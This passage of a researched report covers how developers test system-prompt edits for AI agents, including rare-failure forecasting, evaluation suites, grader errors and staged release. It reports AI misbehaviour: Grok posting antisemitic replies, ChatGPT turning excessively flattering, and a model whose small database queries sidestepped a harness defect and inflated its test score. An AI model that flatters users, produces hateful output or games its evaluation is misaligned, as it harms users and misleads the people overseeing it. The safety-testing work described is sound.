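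The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was off by 0.12. But developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the sample has made the unacceptable action the more likely choice. In those cases the average error was 0.14 for the first method and 0.18 for the simpler one, so the advantage was much smaller. When they averaged results over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

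They also forecast what share of system prompts would make the model choose the unacceptable action on a question. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 11, so if the forecast is one system prompt in 10,000, the true figure could easily be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. Forecasts from the bell curve were typically off by a factor of more than 10,000. An error of a factor of 11 may be acceptable to a company that wants a rough idea of a risk before release, but it is far too large to show whether an edit has doubled that risk.

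The method assumes that users' requests will come from the same mix as the test requests, so it can't account for a new group of users or for attackers who adapt to the model. The ten highest scores also vary from one sample to the next, and a small sample may not reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the number of requests they had tested, whereas a popular service may receive billions.

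Applying the method to agents would take much more computation. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers read each probability directly from the model's output. An agent's failure depends on a whole run, so a developer would have to estimate each probability by repeating runs. If a request leads to failure in one of every 10,000 runs, 100 runs will almost certainly show no failures. The experiment also pooled its 21 domains, so it doesn't show whether a sample of medical system prompts can predict what happens with legal ones.

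### Choosing which requests to run again

A developer who can't run every request many times can repeat the ones where failures seem most likely. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested a way to choose those requests. They tested it on two small models, using AIRBench, a set of 5,694 requests designed to elicit unsafe answers.

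First, the researchers collected five responses to each request. Five safe responses are weak evidence, because a request that causes an unsafe response 2% of the time will still produce five safe ones 90% of the time. They then trained a program on those results to predict which requests cause failures, using each request's meaning, length, vocabulary and similar features. They grouped requests with related aims and scored each group with a version of the program trained on the other groups. Finally, they ranked the requests that had produced no failures by score and checked the ranking against 150 new responses to each request.

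| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses with 5 responses per request | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses with 150 responses per request | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Requests with no failure in 5 responses | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Share of those that failed at least once in 150 | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Share that failed among the top-ranked tenth | 40.8% | 7.1% |

Because there were so many requests, five responses per request were enough to estimate the overall failure rate, but not to identify which requests could cause failures. For Qwen, 790 requests that had looked safe later produced at least one unsafe response. Rerunning only the top-ranked tenth would have found 25% of such requests for Qwen and 19% for Gemma, compared with 10% for a random tenth.

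A developer may not need the trained program. Ranking requests by their similarity to five known failures worked almost as well. It found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random choice for Qwen and 1.7 times as many for Gemma, compared with 2.5 and 1.9 times as many for the program. Choosing the longest requests helped with Gemma but did worse than random choice with Qwen.

Some of the hidden failures may be mistakes by the language model that judged the responses. This judge agreed with a human reviewer on 80% of a sample of 200. Even a small error rate matters because one unsafe verdict in 150 responses counts as a failure. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, about 14% of requests that received only safe responses would appear to fail at least once, which is close to the 16% found for Qwen. Gemma's 3.8% suggests that the judge made fewer such errors on its responses.

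The researchers also tested Qwen on 313 requests from another benchmark, with and without a short system prompt that told it to refuse harmful requests. They collected 25 responses to each request. Without the safety instructions, 57 requests caused at least one unsafe response, 21 of them only after the first five responses. With the instructions, six requests did, two of them only after the first five. The instructions therefore reduced both the failures that five responses would reveal and those that they would miss, but too few failures remained to test the ranking properly.

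The ranking helps developers decide where to look, but most of the hidden failures were outside the top tenth. Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score doesn't mean a request is safe, and that developers need to test again when the system changes. Editing the prompt can make different requests risky, so a developer who reruns only the requests that looked risky under the old prompt could miss failures the new one introduces.

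## Tests run before a prompt change is released

Before releasing an edited prompt, a developer can run the old and new versions on an evaluation suite, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring each run. Comparing the results can reveal harm that nobody predicted, but only if the suite includes tasks where the harm would occur and the scoring rule detects it.

### An edit to a legal research agent

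Suppose a law firm's agent answers legal questions by searching a database of court decisions and writing memos that cite them. Lawyers complain that some memos rely on cases that a later court has overruled. The agent has a citation checker, a tool that lists what later courts said about a decision, but rarely uses it. The developer adds a sentence to the system prompt: "Before citing a case, check whether a later court has overruled it."

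The developer first writes down the intended effect, which is fewer memos that cite overruled cases. The developer then lists the behaviours that must not get worse: correct answers, accurate quotations and the use of old decisions that are still valid. Old decisions are on the list because an agent could avoid overruled cases by ignoring anything old. The developer also sets the conditions for release before the first run, so that they can't be chosen to fit the results. Memos that cite overruled cases must become at least five percentage points less common, and the test must rule out a fall of more than three percentage points in correct answers.

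The suite has 400 tasks. In 200 of them, the search results include an overruled case that looks relevant. The other 200 include no such case, and in 80 of those the leading decision is more than 50 years old and still valid. A suite with only the first kind of task would measure the intended effect of the prompt change but miss most of the possible harm.

The developer runs both prompts on all 400 tasks with the same model, tools and copy of the database. These results are invented.

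| Behaviour | Tasks | Scoring method | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo cites an overruled case | 200 | Look up each citation | 18% | 5% |
| Memo answers the question correctly | 400 | A lawyer grades the memo | 81% | 80% |
| Memo cites the leading old decision | 80 | Search the memo for the case | 90% | 75% |
| All quotations are accurate | 400 | Compare them with the decisions | 97% | 97% |

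The edit had its intended effect, but it also made the agent omit old decisions that it should have cited. In 14 of the 80 tasks, only the old prompt's memo cited the leading decision, and in two, only the new prompt's memo did. If the edit had no effect on whether the agent cited these decisions, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

The one-point fall in correct answers could be chance. The old prompt got 22 tasks right that the new one got wrong, and the new one got 18 right that the old one got wrong. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about four points to a gain of about two, so the test doesn't rule out a three-point fall. If a developer accepts every edit that doesn't cause a statistically significant fall, harmful edits are more likely to pass when the suite has fewer tasks.

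The developer then reads the trajectories of the 14 tasks and finds that the agent dropped every case the citation checker flagged. The checker flags decisions that later courts criticised or narrowed, as well as those they overruled. The developer adds "Leave out a case only if a later court has overruled it on the point you are citing it for" to the prompt and runs the suite again. Because the developer wrote this revision after seeing the failures on the first set, the second run also includes new tasks with old decisions.

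Reading trajectories can also expose a false gain. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a test by Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, that showed a large improvement from a newer model. The trajectories showed that the model was limiting the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once Buleandra repaired the harness, much of the improvement disappeared. The test compared models, but a prompt instruction such as "Keep queries small" could produce the same false gain.

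Published prompt comparisons sometimes change more than the prompt. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared 2,000 new coding runs using revised prompts with public results for the original prompts. For three of the four models, the public results came from different releases of the harness than the new runs, so the harness could account for part of any difference. The new runs cost about $1,600, or 80 cents each. At that price, the law firm's 800 runs would cost $640.

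### Scoring runs whose wording varies

Programmers often test ordinary software by comparing its output with a stored copy, and any difference counts as a failure. This doesn't work for an agent's memos, because their wording nearly always differs between runs, even when the prompt hasn't changed.

Developers check particular properties of a run instead of its similarity to an earlier one, because similar texts can have opposite meanings. "The court overruled *Smith*" and "The court did not overrule *Smith*" differ by only a few words, so a looser comparison that accepts any text above a similarity threshold could accept one in place of the other. A lawyer who relied on the wrong one could lose the case.

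One approach is to check the final state, meaning what exists after the run. For the research agent, software can confirm that the memo is in the right client's folder and that every case it cites exists. These checks don't depend on the memo's wording or on how the agent produced it, so a run can pass even if the agent opened another client's confidential file.

Rules on tool calls check the steps an agent took. A program can search the trajectory for a call to the citation checker with the name of each cited case, or for a call that opens a forbidden folder. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that researchers at BMW and Amazon Web Services developed for writing such rules. The system records each use of the model, a tool or the agent's memory, and a test then checks that the record contains the required calls.

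In one example, a driver tells a support agent that he has a new phone number and asks it to update his data. The test passes if the agent looked up the customer and then called the update tool with the right customer number and phone number. Developers can translate the driver's message into German or Chinese and keep the same rule, because the agent must make the same calls in any language.

Kohl and colleagues also use mocks, stand-ins that return prewritten replies. To test how an agent books an appointment for winter tyres, they script the model's first replies, which include a vehicle check, and then let the real model handle the booking. The test reaches the booking every time and costs less than a full conversation.

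A mocked model returns the same reply whatever the prompt contains, so a test that uses only mocked replies can't detect how a prompt edit changes the model's behaviour. Such a test can still show that the harness handles a tool call properly. To test an edit, the developer needs to run the real model at every step the edit might change. If the research agent's first search is scripted, the test will miss an edit that changes its search terms.

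Rules about order can also reject good work. One of Kohl and colleagues' agents diagnoses faults in cloud software, and a test requires it to study the system's design before reading the error logs, because the same error message can come from several services. But a rule that the research agent must check citations before writing would fail a run that checked them all at the end, even though that run would serve the lawyer equally well.

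Kohl and colleagues report faster diagnosis of failures and more reusable tests, but these are only observations from their own projects. They acknowledge that only a large study comparing results with and without such tests could measure the benefit.

Neither type of check can show whether a memo is persuasive or whether its reading of a judgment is correct. The firm needs a lawyer to grade the memos on both, without knowing which prompt produced them. Wang and colleagues' tests of instruction files showed that automatic checks alone can exaggerate a gain.

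### Errors made by model graders

Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model to grade the runs. Model grading is usually fast enough. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) used a model to grade 50 short responses in 3.4 seconds by sending 20 requests at a time.

A model's grades can differ from a person's, as in Broadwater and Broadwater's study, and from another model's, as in the review of Zhang and Guo's data. The form of the question may also affect the grade, as it did when models judged insurance disputes for Purushothama and colleagues. A developer can check for this by asking the grader both "Is this memo correct?" and "Does this memo contain a legal error?" and seeing whether the answers are consistent.

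The effect of these errors on a comparison depends on whether they are the same for both prompts. Let *p* be the true share of good memos, *t* the chance that the grader passes a good memo and *f* the chance that it passes a bad one:

measured pass rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

If *t* and *f* are the same for both prompts, then:

measured effect = (t − f) × true effect

Suppose the grader passes 90% of good memos and 20% of bad ones. If the share of good memos falls by 10 points, the measured pass rate will fall by only 7, because 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 7. The measured change is in the right direction, but the developer will need more runs to detect the smaller difference.

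A prompt edit can change the grader's errors, so the measured pass rate can rise even when the agent's work gets worse. Suppose the new prompt makes the agent write more confidently, and the grader now passes 30% of bad memos instead of 20%, while still passing 90% of good ones. If the true share of good memos falls from 80% to 78%, the measured pass rate rises from 76% to 76.8%.

To look for such a change, a lawyer can grade a random sample of memos from each prompt, including some that the grader passed and some that it failed. This gives an estimate of *t* and *f* for each prompt, and the developer can then solve the first formula for *p*:

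p = (measured pass rate − f) / (t − f)

With a small sample, the estimates of *t* and *f* will be rough, and so will the corrected rate. Asking the grader to look for specific faults, as Sturgeon and colleagues did, may also help.

Lee and Kahng's tool shows the grader examples the user has already labelled, and lets the user overrule any grade. The examples bring the grader closer to that user's standards, but may also lead it to repeat the user's mistakes.

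### Slices of a suite

The developer could see the legal edit's effect on old decisions because they had thought to test the 80 tasks with an old leading decision as a separate group. A group of test cases that share a feature is called a slice. A developer who doesn't foresee a harm may not create the slice that would reveal it.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied prompts that detect toxic comments. Companies often updated the underlying models without telling developers, and an update could make a working prompt perform worse. The researchers argued for comparing versions on slices, or groups of similar comments, because a single new failure may be chance and an overall score can hide a serious loss on one kind of comment.

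*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) automates both the creation of slices and the choice of which to test first. It uses mini-SWE-agent, which fixes software bugs, and 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task includes the fix that the project's programmers accepted and tests that show whether a fix works.

CASPER works as follows:

1. Run the old version on all 500 tasks and calculate ten figures from each trajectory. These include the share of steps spent on testing and the share of the files in the accepted repair that the agent also edited.
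2. Divide the tasks into slices of 5 to 19. An evolutionary search starts with random divisions, then combines and alters the best ones over thousands of rounds. It favours slices in which the old version passed nearly every task or failed nearly every task, and in which the trajectories have similar figures.
3. After a change, run the new version on one to four tasks from each slice.
4. Compare the failure rates of those tasks under the two versions. A program trained on earlier changes uses this difference, and the share of the slice that was run, to classify each slice as worse, better or unchanged.
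5. Rank the slices the program classified as worse first, then the better ones, then the unchanged ones. Within each class, the highest places go to slices whose trajectories changed most in ways that are linked to success or failure.

The developer can then run the remaining tasks in the highest-ranked slices and stop when the budget runs out.

The slices group tasks by how the agent worked, not by subject. In a legal version, one slice might contain tasks from both employment and property law because the agent searched repeatedly and gave up on them. The developer would have to read the tasks to learn what they have in common. A legal version would also need new figures to replace those about edited files.

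Muse and colleagues tested CASPER on two model changes and two real prompt edits by mini-SWE-agent's developers. They ran the edited prompts with Devstral Small 2, an open model. The first edit renamed the submission command and told the agent to submit its repair only after it had finished all reading, editing and testing. The share of tasks solved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%, and 28 of 52 slices got worse. The second edit replaced a strict text format for commands with tool calls. The share solved rose from 37.8% to 62.4%, but 12 of 60 slices got worse.

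Some of those slices probably got worse by chance. Muse and colleagues ran each version once and counted a slice as worse if it had even one more failure. The search also targeted slices in which the old version passed nearly everything. These slices had little room to improve, and rerunning the old prompt would probably make some of them look worse too.

Checking slices in CASPER's order revealed harmed slices earlier than checking them in random order. Muse and colleagues plotted the share of harmed slices found against the share of slices checked, and calculated the area under the curve. On sets with equal numbers of harmed and unharmed slices, CASPER's area was 34% to 49% larger than the random order's for the first edit and 27% to 44% larger for the second. For the two model changes, it was 8% to 46% larger.

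These percentages are hard to convert into savings. If the curve covered the whole list, a random order would produce an area of about 0.5, but the reported figures are 0.40 to 0.45, so part of the list may be missing from the calculation. For each change, Muse and colleagues also report the best of 12 versions of the method, which makes the advantage look larger than a developer could expect from a version chosen in advance.

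Producing the ranking requires new runs. Running one task from each of 52 slices takes 52 runs, about a tenth of the full suite, and running four from each takes 208, or 42%. Muse and colleagues don't report how much time or money this saves.

A simpler rule, starting with the slices that the old version passed, might also beat a random order. A slice can't get worse if the old version failed every task in it, and a developer could set this order without running anything new. Muse and colleagues didn't compare CASPER with this rule.

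The program that classified the slices flagged 88% of those that got worse after the first edit and 75% of those that got worse after the second. Of the slices it flagged, 21% had not got worse after the first edit, and 15% had not after the second. A developer who tested only the flagged slices after the second edit would have missed a quarter of the harmed ones. The ranking is useful for finding problems early, but a developer who needs evidence that an edit is safe still has to run the whole suite.

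### Frozen suites and growing suites

A company that changes its tests along with its prompt can't tell which of the two changed the score. For software in regulated fields such as clinical research, *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends a frozen suite, a compact set of important tasks that stays the same from one version to the next.

Zhou's suite combines questions with known answers, requests the system should refuse, attempts to extract private data, and pairs of requests that differ only in a detail such as a patient's age. It also includes tasks the system has failed before. The company runs the suite whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the way the system ranks documents, and whenever it makes major changes to the documents themselves. Changes in wording are acceptable, but a new factual error or a weaker refusal counts as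 a regression. A record of each comparison helps the company explain to an auditor why it accepted or reversed a change.

Zhou suggests that running only part of the suite might be enough for minor prompt changes, which would save time. But it is hard to decide which changes are minor. An edit's length is a poor guide, so a company would need another way to estimate the risk.

Zhou based the proposal on published research and on work with an assistant for a clinical research platform, but hasn't tested whether it reduces errors in practice. The framework sets no threshold for rejecting a change, so two companies could follow it and reach opposite decisions on the same results.

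Lee and Kahng instead let the test suite grow as the author revised the prompt. Their tool generates requests that the current instructions may handle badly. When the author marks a response as wrong and gives a reason, the tool writes three similar requests so the author can check whether the reason applies to them too. It then suggests a revision and runs the old and new instructions on all the examples collected so far.

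Sixteen people with some training in AI used this tool and a simpler one to write instructions for moderating comments, spending up to ten minutes on each tool. The simpler tool let them add their own examples but did not generate any or suggest revisions. The participants then labelled 20 real comments as acceptable or not, and the researchers compared these labels with the model's decisions.

| Average per participant | Simpler tool | Growing test set |
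|---|---|---|
| Test examples collected | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| Decisions that differed from those under the starting instructions, out of 20 | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Match with the participant's own labels (F1) | 0.56 | 0.69 |

F1 is a score that reaches 1 when the model and the participant agree on every comment. The difference in F1 was statistically significant, but the difference in the number of changed decisions (3.25 versus 4.25) was not. The number of changed decisions is a weak measure of success because a revision can make good decisions worse.

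The better match can't be credited to the growing test set alone, because participants who used the full tool also received suggested revisions. Their final instructions averaged 111 words, compared with 81. The participants also labelled the 20 comments after writing the instructions, and the examples they had seen may have changed their views. The task was to classify single comments, so the study doesn't show whether the method would work for an agent.

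A company could combine the two approaches by keeping a frozen suite to compare versions and adding new failures to a separate suite. At fixed intervals, it could move tasks from the separate suite into the frozen one and rerun the current prompt on the updated suite to set a new baseline.

### Removing one line at a time

System prompts accumulate instructions that may no longer do anything. Developers can look for these by ablation, which means removing one line, rerunning the test suite, and restoring the line before removing the next. If the results don't change without a line, it looks unnecessary.

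This conclusion can be wrong when two lines serve the same purpose. For example, the research agent's prompt might contain both "Copy quotations word for word from the decision" and "Before you finish, check every quotation against the decision".

| Prompt | Memos with a misquotation |
|---|---|
| Both lines | 3% |
| Without "Copy quotations..." | 4% |
| Without "Before you finish..." | 4% |
| Without either line | 15% |

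Removing one line adds one point, which a test could easily miss. A developer might then delete both and add 12 points. The interaction between the two lines is the difference between the effect of removing both and the sum of the separate effects:

interaction = 12 − (1 + 1) = 10 percentage points

Two lines in a prompt can interfere with each other. For example, an instruction to list every exception may look harmful only because another line limits the memo to one page. Removing either line could then improve the memo, while removing both might make it worse.

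Overlap may also explain why Meng and colleagues' biomedical agents scored almost as well without their role prompts.

Testing every combination of lines in a prompt is impractical. Removing one line at a time from a 40-line prompt produces 40 versions to test, plus the original. At 400 tasks per version and 80 cents per run, that would cost about $13,000. Testing the removal of each of the 780 pairs of lines would cost about $250,000 more, and interactions can involve three or more lines.

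A developer can avoid the mistake in the quotation example without testing every pair of lines by deleting one line, then repeating the ablation on the shorter prompt before deleting another. With "Copy quotations..." gone, removing the other line raises the misquotation rate from 4% to 15%, which shows that the line is needed.

Another method is to include each line in a run with a probability of one half. The developer then compares the runs that included a given line with those that didn't, so every run provides information about all 40 lines. Each quotation line would have an average effect of six points, halfway between its effect when the other is present (one point) and when it is absent (11 points). This reveals lines that matter only when another is absent. But the average describes prompts with about half their lines missing, so the developer still has to test the final version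 as a whole.

### What developers do in practice

Many developers run much less than a full test suite. Lee and Kahng interviewed five people who develop products with language models, such as a banking chatbot. For everyday edits, they usually looked at a few responses and judged whether the new version felt better. On one team, three developers spent an hour or two entering about 100 requests and kept the system prompt if the results looked good. Another interviewee said that human reviewers could check the system only about once a month.

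Even if all 100 requests had gone well, the true failure rate could still have been about 3%. Five interviews are too few to show how common such habits are, but they suggest that the habits arise because an edit takes seconds and a careful comparison can take days.

Automated tests don't necessarily cover prompt edits either. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined the code of AI agents and found that most of the tests were conventional software tests. Tests of multi-step tool use and of actions the agent shouldn't take were much less systematic. One project checks that the prompts for its secondary agents begin with a fixed header and have their parts in the right order, which confirms that an instruction reaches the model but not that the model follows it.

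Companies that sell models encourage more testing. Anthropic warns that teams without evaluations can get stuck finding problems only after release, when fixing one failure causes others. Its event page *Evals for AI Agents* (2026) claims that most teams with agents can't tell whether a new model improves their product, but the page is promotional and offers no data.

A conference talk listed in Anthropic's *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (2026) describes a more thorough system at Descript, a company that makes video-editing software. Its developers built tests from users' real projects and can replay them with each new model, which gives them results on quality, cost, speed and errors in less than six hours. Signs that users are dissatisfied guide further development.

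### Limits of an evaluation suite

A suite becomes less representative as the agent's work changes. If the law firm starts advising on data protection, a suite of contract and employment questions will miss failures in the new work. The law also changes, and when a court overrules a case that the suite treats as valid, the agent will lose points for correctly leaving it out. Zhou makes a similar point about tests for harmful advice, which become outdated as models and their uses change.

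Prompts can also become overfitted to a test suite. A developer who keeps revising a prompt until it passes will add instructions that suit those particular tasks, and will sometimes keep a version that passed by luck. Suppose ten wordings each have an 80% chance of success on every one of 200 tasks. The best of the ten will score about 84% on average, which looks like a four-point improvement even though all ten are equally good.

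A held-out set, which the developer doesn't use while revising the prompt, gives a fairer estimate. Lee and Kahng used one when they tested their tool on simulated authors with fixed moderation rules. Accuracy on the held-out comments rose from 41% to 52% after the first revision, reached 59% after the seventh and then stopped rising. But a held-out set also loses its value if the developer checks it after every revision and keeps the version that scores best.

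Test results from one domain are weak evidence about another, even if the suite is new and the developer has never seen it. For example, Cartagena and Teixeira's safety reminder helped GPT-5.2 much more in pharmaceuticals than in law. A medical suite might not contain any task that an edit like the one about overruled cases could affect.

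## Prompt changes that failed in use, and staged release

In April 2026, Anthropic released a prompt change that made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse, even though weeks of testing had found no harm. Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April.

### Claude Code's length limit

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote more than its predecessor, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. While preparing to release the model, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to shorten its output. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

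Anthropic tested the prompt internally for several weeks and saw no regressions in the evaluations it ran. It released the limit on 16 April, along with Opus 4.7. While investigating user complaints, it ran ablations with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

A commentator quoted by LeadDev argues that after such a failure a provider should disclose what changed, when, who was affected and how it will prevent a repeat. Anthropic disclosed all four but left out most of what a reader needs to judge the 3% figure. It doesn't give the number of runs or say whether the score fell by 3 percentage points or by 3% of its old value. If the agent had solved 40% of the tasks before, the new rate could be 37% or 38.8%, and the smaller fall would take about six times as many runs to detect. Anthropic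 also doesn't name the evaluation or say how many others it ran. One low score among many can be due to chance, though a drop in two models makes that less likely. The limit also applied to a third model, Sonnet 4.6, for which Anthropic gives no figure.

Anthropic writes that the limit hurt coding in combination with other prompt changes, but doesn't describe those changes. If the harm came from an interaction between instructions, the same limit might do much less damage in another agent's prompt.

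Anthropic also does not explain how the limit lowered the score. The agent may have used the text between tool calls to plan its later steps. In Gong and Wen's logs of prompt edits, phrases asking for brevity were also associated with lower scores on logic problems.

### Why the cause was hard to find

Users had been complaining since early March, weeks before Anthropic released the limit. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes.

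| Change | In use | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The agent seemed less intelligent |
| Stored reasoning deleted | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices |
| Length limit | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The reduction in reasoning affected people who kept the default setting. The deletion affected people who returned to a session after leaving it idle for more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model has access to its reasons for earlier steps. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, to make resuming the session cheaper, but a bug caused the software to delete it again at every later turn.

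For 12 days, a user could have had either of these problems, both or neither. Anthropic had reversed both changes by 16 April, but it then introduced the length limit on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. A user who switched to Opus 4.7 and got worse code couldn't tell whether the model or the prompt was the cause.

At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the agent reproduced the problems. Many employees used a different version from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also hid the deletion bug, and Anthropic took more than a week to find it.

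Outsiders had even less information. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had begun doing less research before editing code and that its reasoning had become shallower. Outsiders can detect a change in behaviour from such logs, but this one could have come from the lower default, the deleted reasoning or both.

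### Instructions added to Grok by mistake

On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Hitler and wrote antisemitic replies to users' posts on the social network X. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a software update from the night before, which had added outdated instructions by mistake. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

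xAI said it had used ablations and other experiments to find the responsible lines, and it named three. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce hateful views that users had already expressed in a thread.

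The effect of the line about tone depends heavily on the thread. It may only make replies friendlier in a polite thread, but it can make them hateful in a hateful one. A developer who tested it on ordinary posts could easily have judged it an improvement.

xAI published no failure rates with and without each line, so outsiders can't check its diagnosis. Simon Willison, in *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, had first suspected two other instructions, one of which encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them. When xAI named its three lines, he noted that the one about offending people had never appeared in the prompts it published. He also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt change could explain the episode, because a similar change would not push other models into racism. Both explanations could be partly right. An ablation can show that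 removing a line stops a behaviour in one model with one prompt, but a model with different training might never have behaved that way with the line in place.

### Other failures, and some with different causes

xAI had blamed instructions before. In February 2025, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. As Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, the company's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had released a prompt change without approval. Babuschkin also said the employee had thought the change would help. In May, Grok began to insert claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on almost any topic. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, according to *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*, so the modification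 was probably to the prompt.

Several failures that looked similar to users had causes other than prompt changes. ChatGPT became excessively flattering in April 2025 because OpenAI had changed the model, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) explains. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a decline in the quality of Claude's answers that August and September to infrastructure bugs.

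In 2026, ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that playful replies had scored well when it trained the model for a "Nerdy" personality. The habit then spread to replies to users who hadn't chosen that personality. To fix this, OpenAI added an instruction to its prompt not to mention goblins and other creatures unless they were relevant.

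### Version records and review

A version record stores every prompt with its date, author and purpose. A review rule requires a second person to approve each change. If software had enforced such a rule at xAI, the employee could not have released the February change alone. But the rule probably wouldn't have stopped Claude Code's length limit, because a reviewer would have seen a sensible purpose and several weeks of clean test results.

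The record also has to contain the text the model receives. xAI published prompts on GitHub, but the lines it blamed in July came from another part of its software. If xAI had stored complete requests and automatically compared them from one day to the next, it could have seen the added lines soon after the update went live.

Public release notes are a poor substitute for such a record. Anthropic's *Changelog* has more than 30 entries for the versions of Claude Code released on 16 April, and none mentions the length limit. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* describes another change that the notes omitted. According to the user who found it, a version released on 2 April altered the date format and an apostrophe in the system prompt when a user's settings suggested a link to China. An Anthropic employee called this an experiment to prevent account abuse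 and said the company was removing it. Nobody has shown that it affected the agent's work, but an outsider comparing two users' runs would have assumed that both had the same prompt.

### Releasing a change to some users first

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users and increases the share if no problem appears. It can also set a minimum time for each stage, often called a soak period. If the company chooses the first users at random, it can compare them with everyone else over the same days.

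This comparison would have separated the effect of Claude Code's length limit from that of the new model. Anthropic could have given Opus 4.7 to everyone who wanted it and added the length limit to the prompt for a random half of them. Both groups would have had the same model, so any difference between them beyond chance would have come from the length limit.

Anthropic could already release features gradually, since it described a tool for Windows users as "progressively rolling out" in its notes for that day. Its later promise of gradual releases suggests that it did not release the length limit this way.

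Releasing a new prompt to a small group first limits the harm it can do but also makes problems slower to detect. Suppose an agent handles 50,000 sessions a day, and a new prompt, used in 1% of them, lowers the success rate from 80% to 77%. The company knows the old prompt's success rate almost exactly because so many sessions use it, so it needs about 1,560 sessions with the new prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At 500 a day, that takes just over three days. But a company often learns whether a session succeeded only when the user rates it. If users rate 5% of sessions, the same test takes about two months. It takes longer if the same people account for many of the sessions.

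Grok's failure was extreme enough to recognise without such a calculation. xAI noticed the hateful replies on the morning after the update, so keeping the update at 1% of traffic for a day would probably have prevented most of them, though some would still have appeared in public. The staged release would also have had to cover all of Grok's software, because nobody had deliberately edited the prompt.

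Waiting helps most with harms that take time to develop. Claude Code's deletion bug appeared only when a user returned to a session after an hour away, so tests using only fresh sessions would have missed it. But waiting was not enough to reveal the harm from the length limit, which Anthropic had tested for weeks with evaluations that didn't detect it.

When several changes overlap, a company can assign each one at random, independently of the others. Three changes produce eight groups of users, from those with none to those with all three, and every user provides information about every change. The company must record who received which changes, or its experiments can hide a fault, as two of Anthropic's did.

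### Monitoring and user reports

After a release, a company can monitor signs of trouble such as failed tool calls, repeated requests and work that users undo, but an overall rate can hide a problem that affects only some sessions. If users resume 10% of sessions after a long break, and a bug lowers success in those sessions by 20 percentage points, the overall success rate falls by only two. The company would see the full 20-point drop only if someone thought to score resumed sessions separately.

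A company whose agent works in several domains can monitor each one separately, but problems will take longer to detect in domains with fewer sessions. If legal work makes up 5% of sessions in the example above, detecting a three-point fall there takes about two months, even if the company knows the result of every session. Monitoring by subject might not have revealed Grok's problem quickly, because the effect of the harmful lines depended on a thread's tone, and threads can turn hateful on any subject.

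The choice of measure matters too. The length limit was meant to reduce the number of tokens, so a company that monitored only length and cost would have recorded a success. Anthropic also had a more direct measure, a survey of session quality, which it added a month before the length limit, according to its release notes for 14 March. Anthropic doesn't say whether the ratings fell in April.

It credits users with making the diagnosis possible by using Claude Code's feedback command and posting examples online that Anthropic could reproduce. User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they are slow and vague. More than a month passed between the first change and its reversal, and complaints that the agent seemed less intelligent didn't point to a particular cause.

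Reports are most useful when people can see the harm. A programmer will often notice broken code, but a patient has no reason to know that the clinic's agent should have asked about new symptoms. One user quoted by InfoQ, writing about a different problem in Claude Code, warned that when an agent works unattended, a drop in quality can also go unnoticed until several tasks later.

### Rollback

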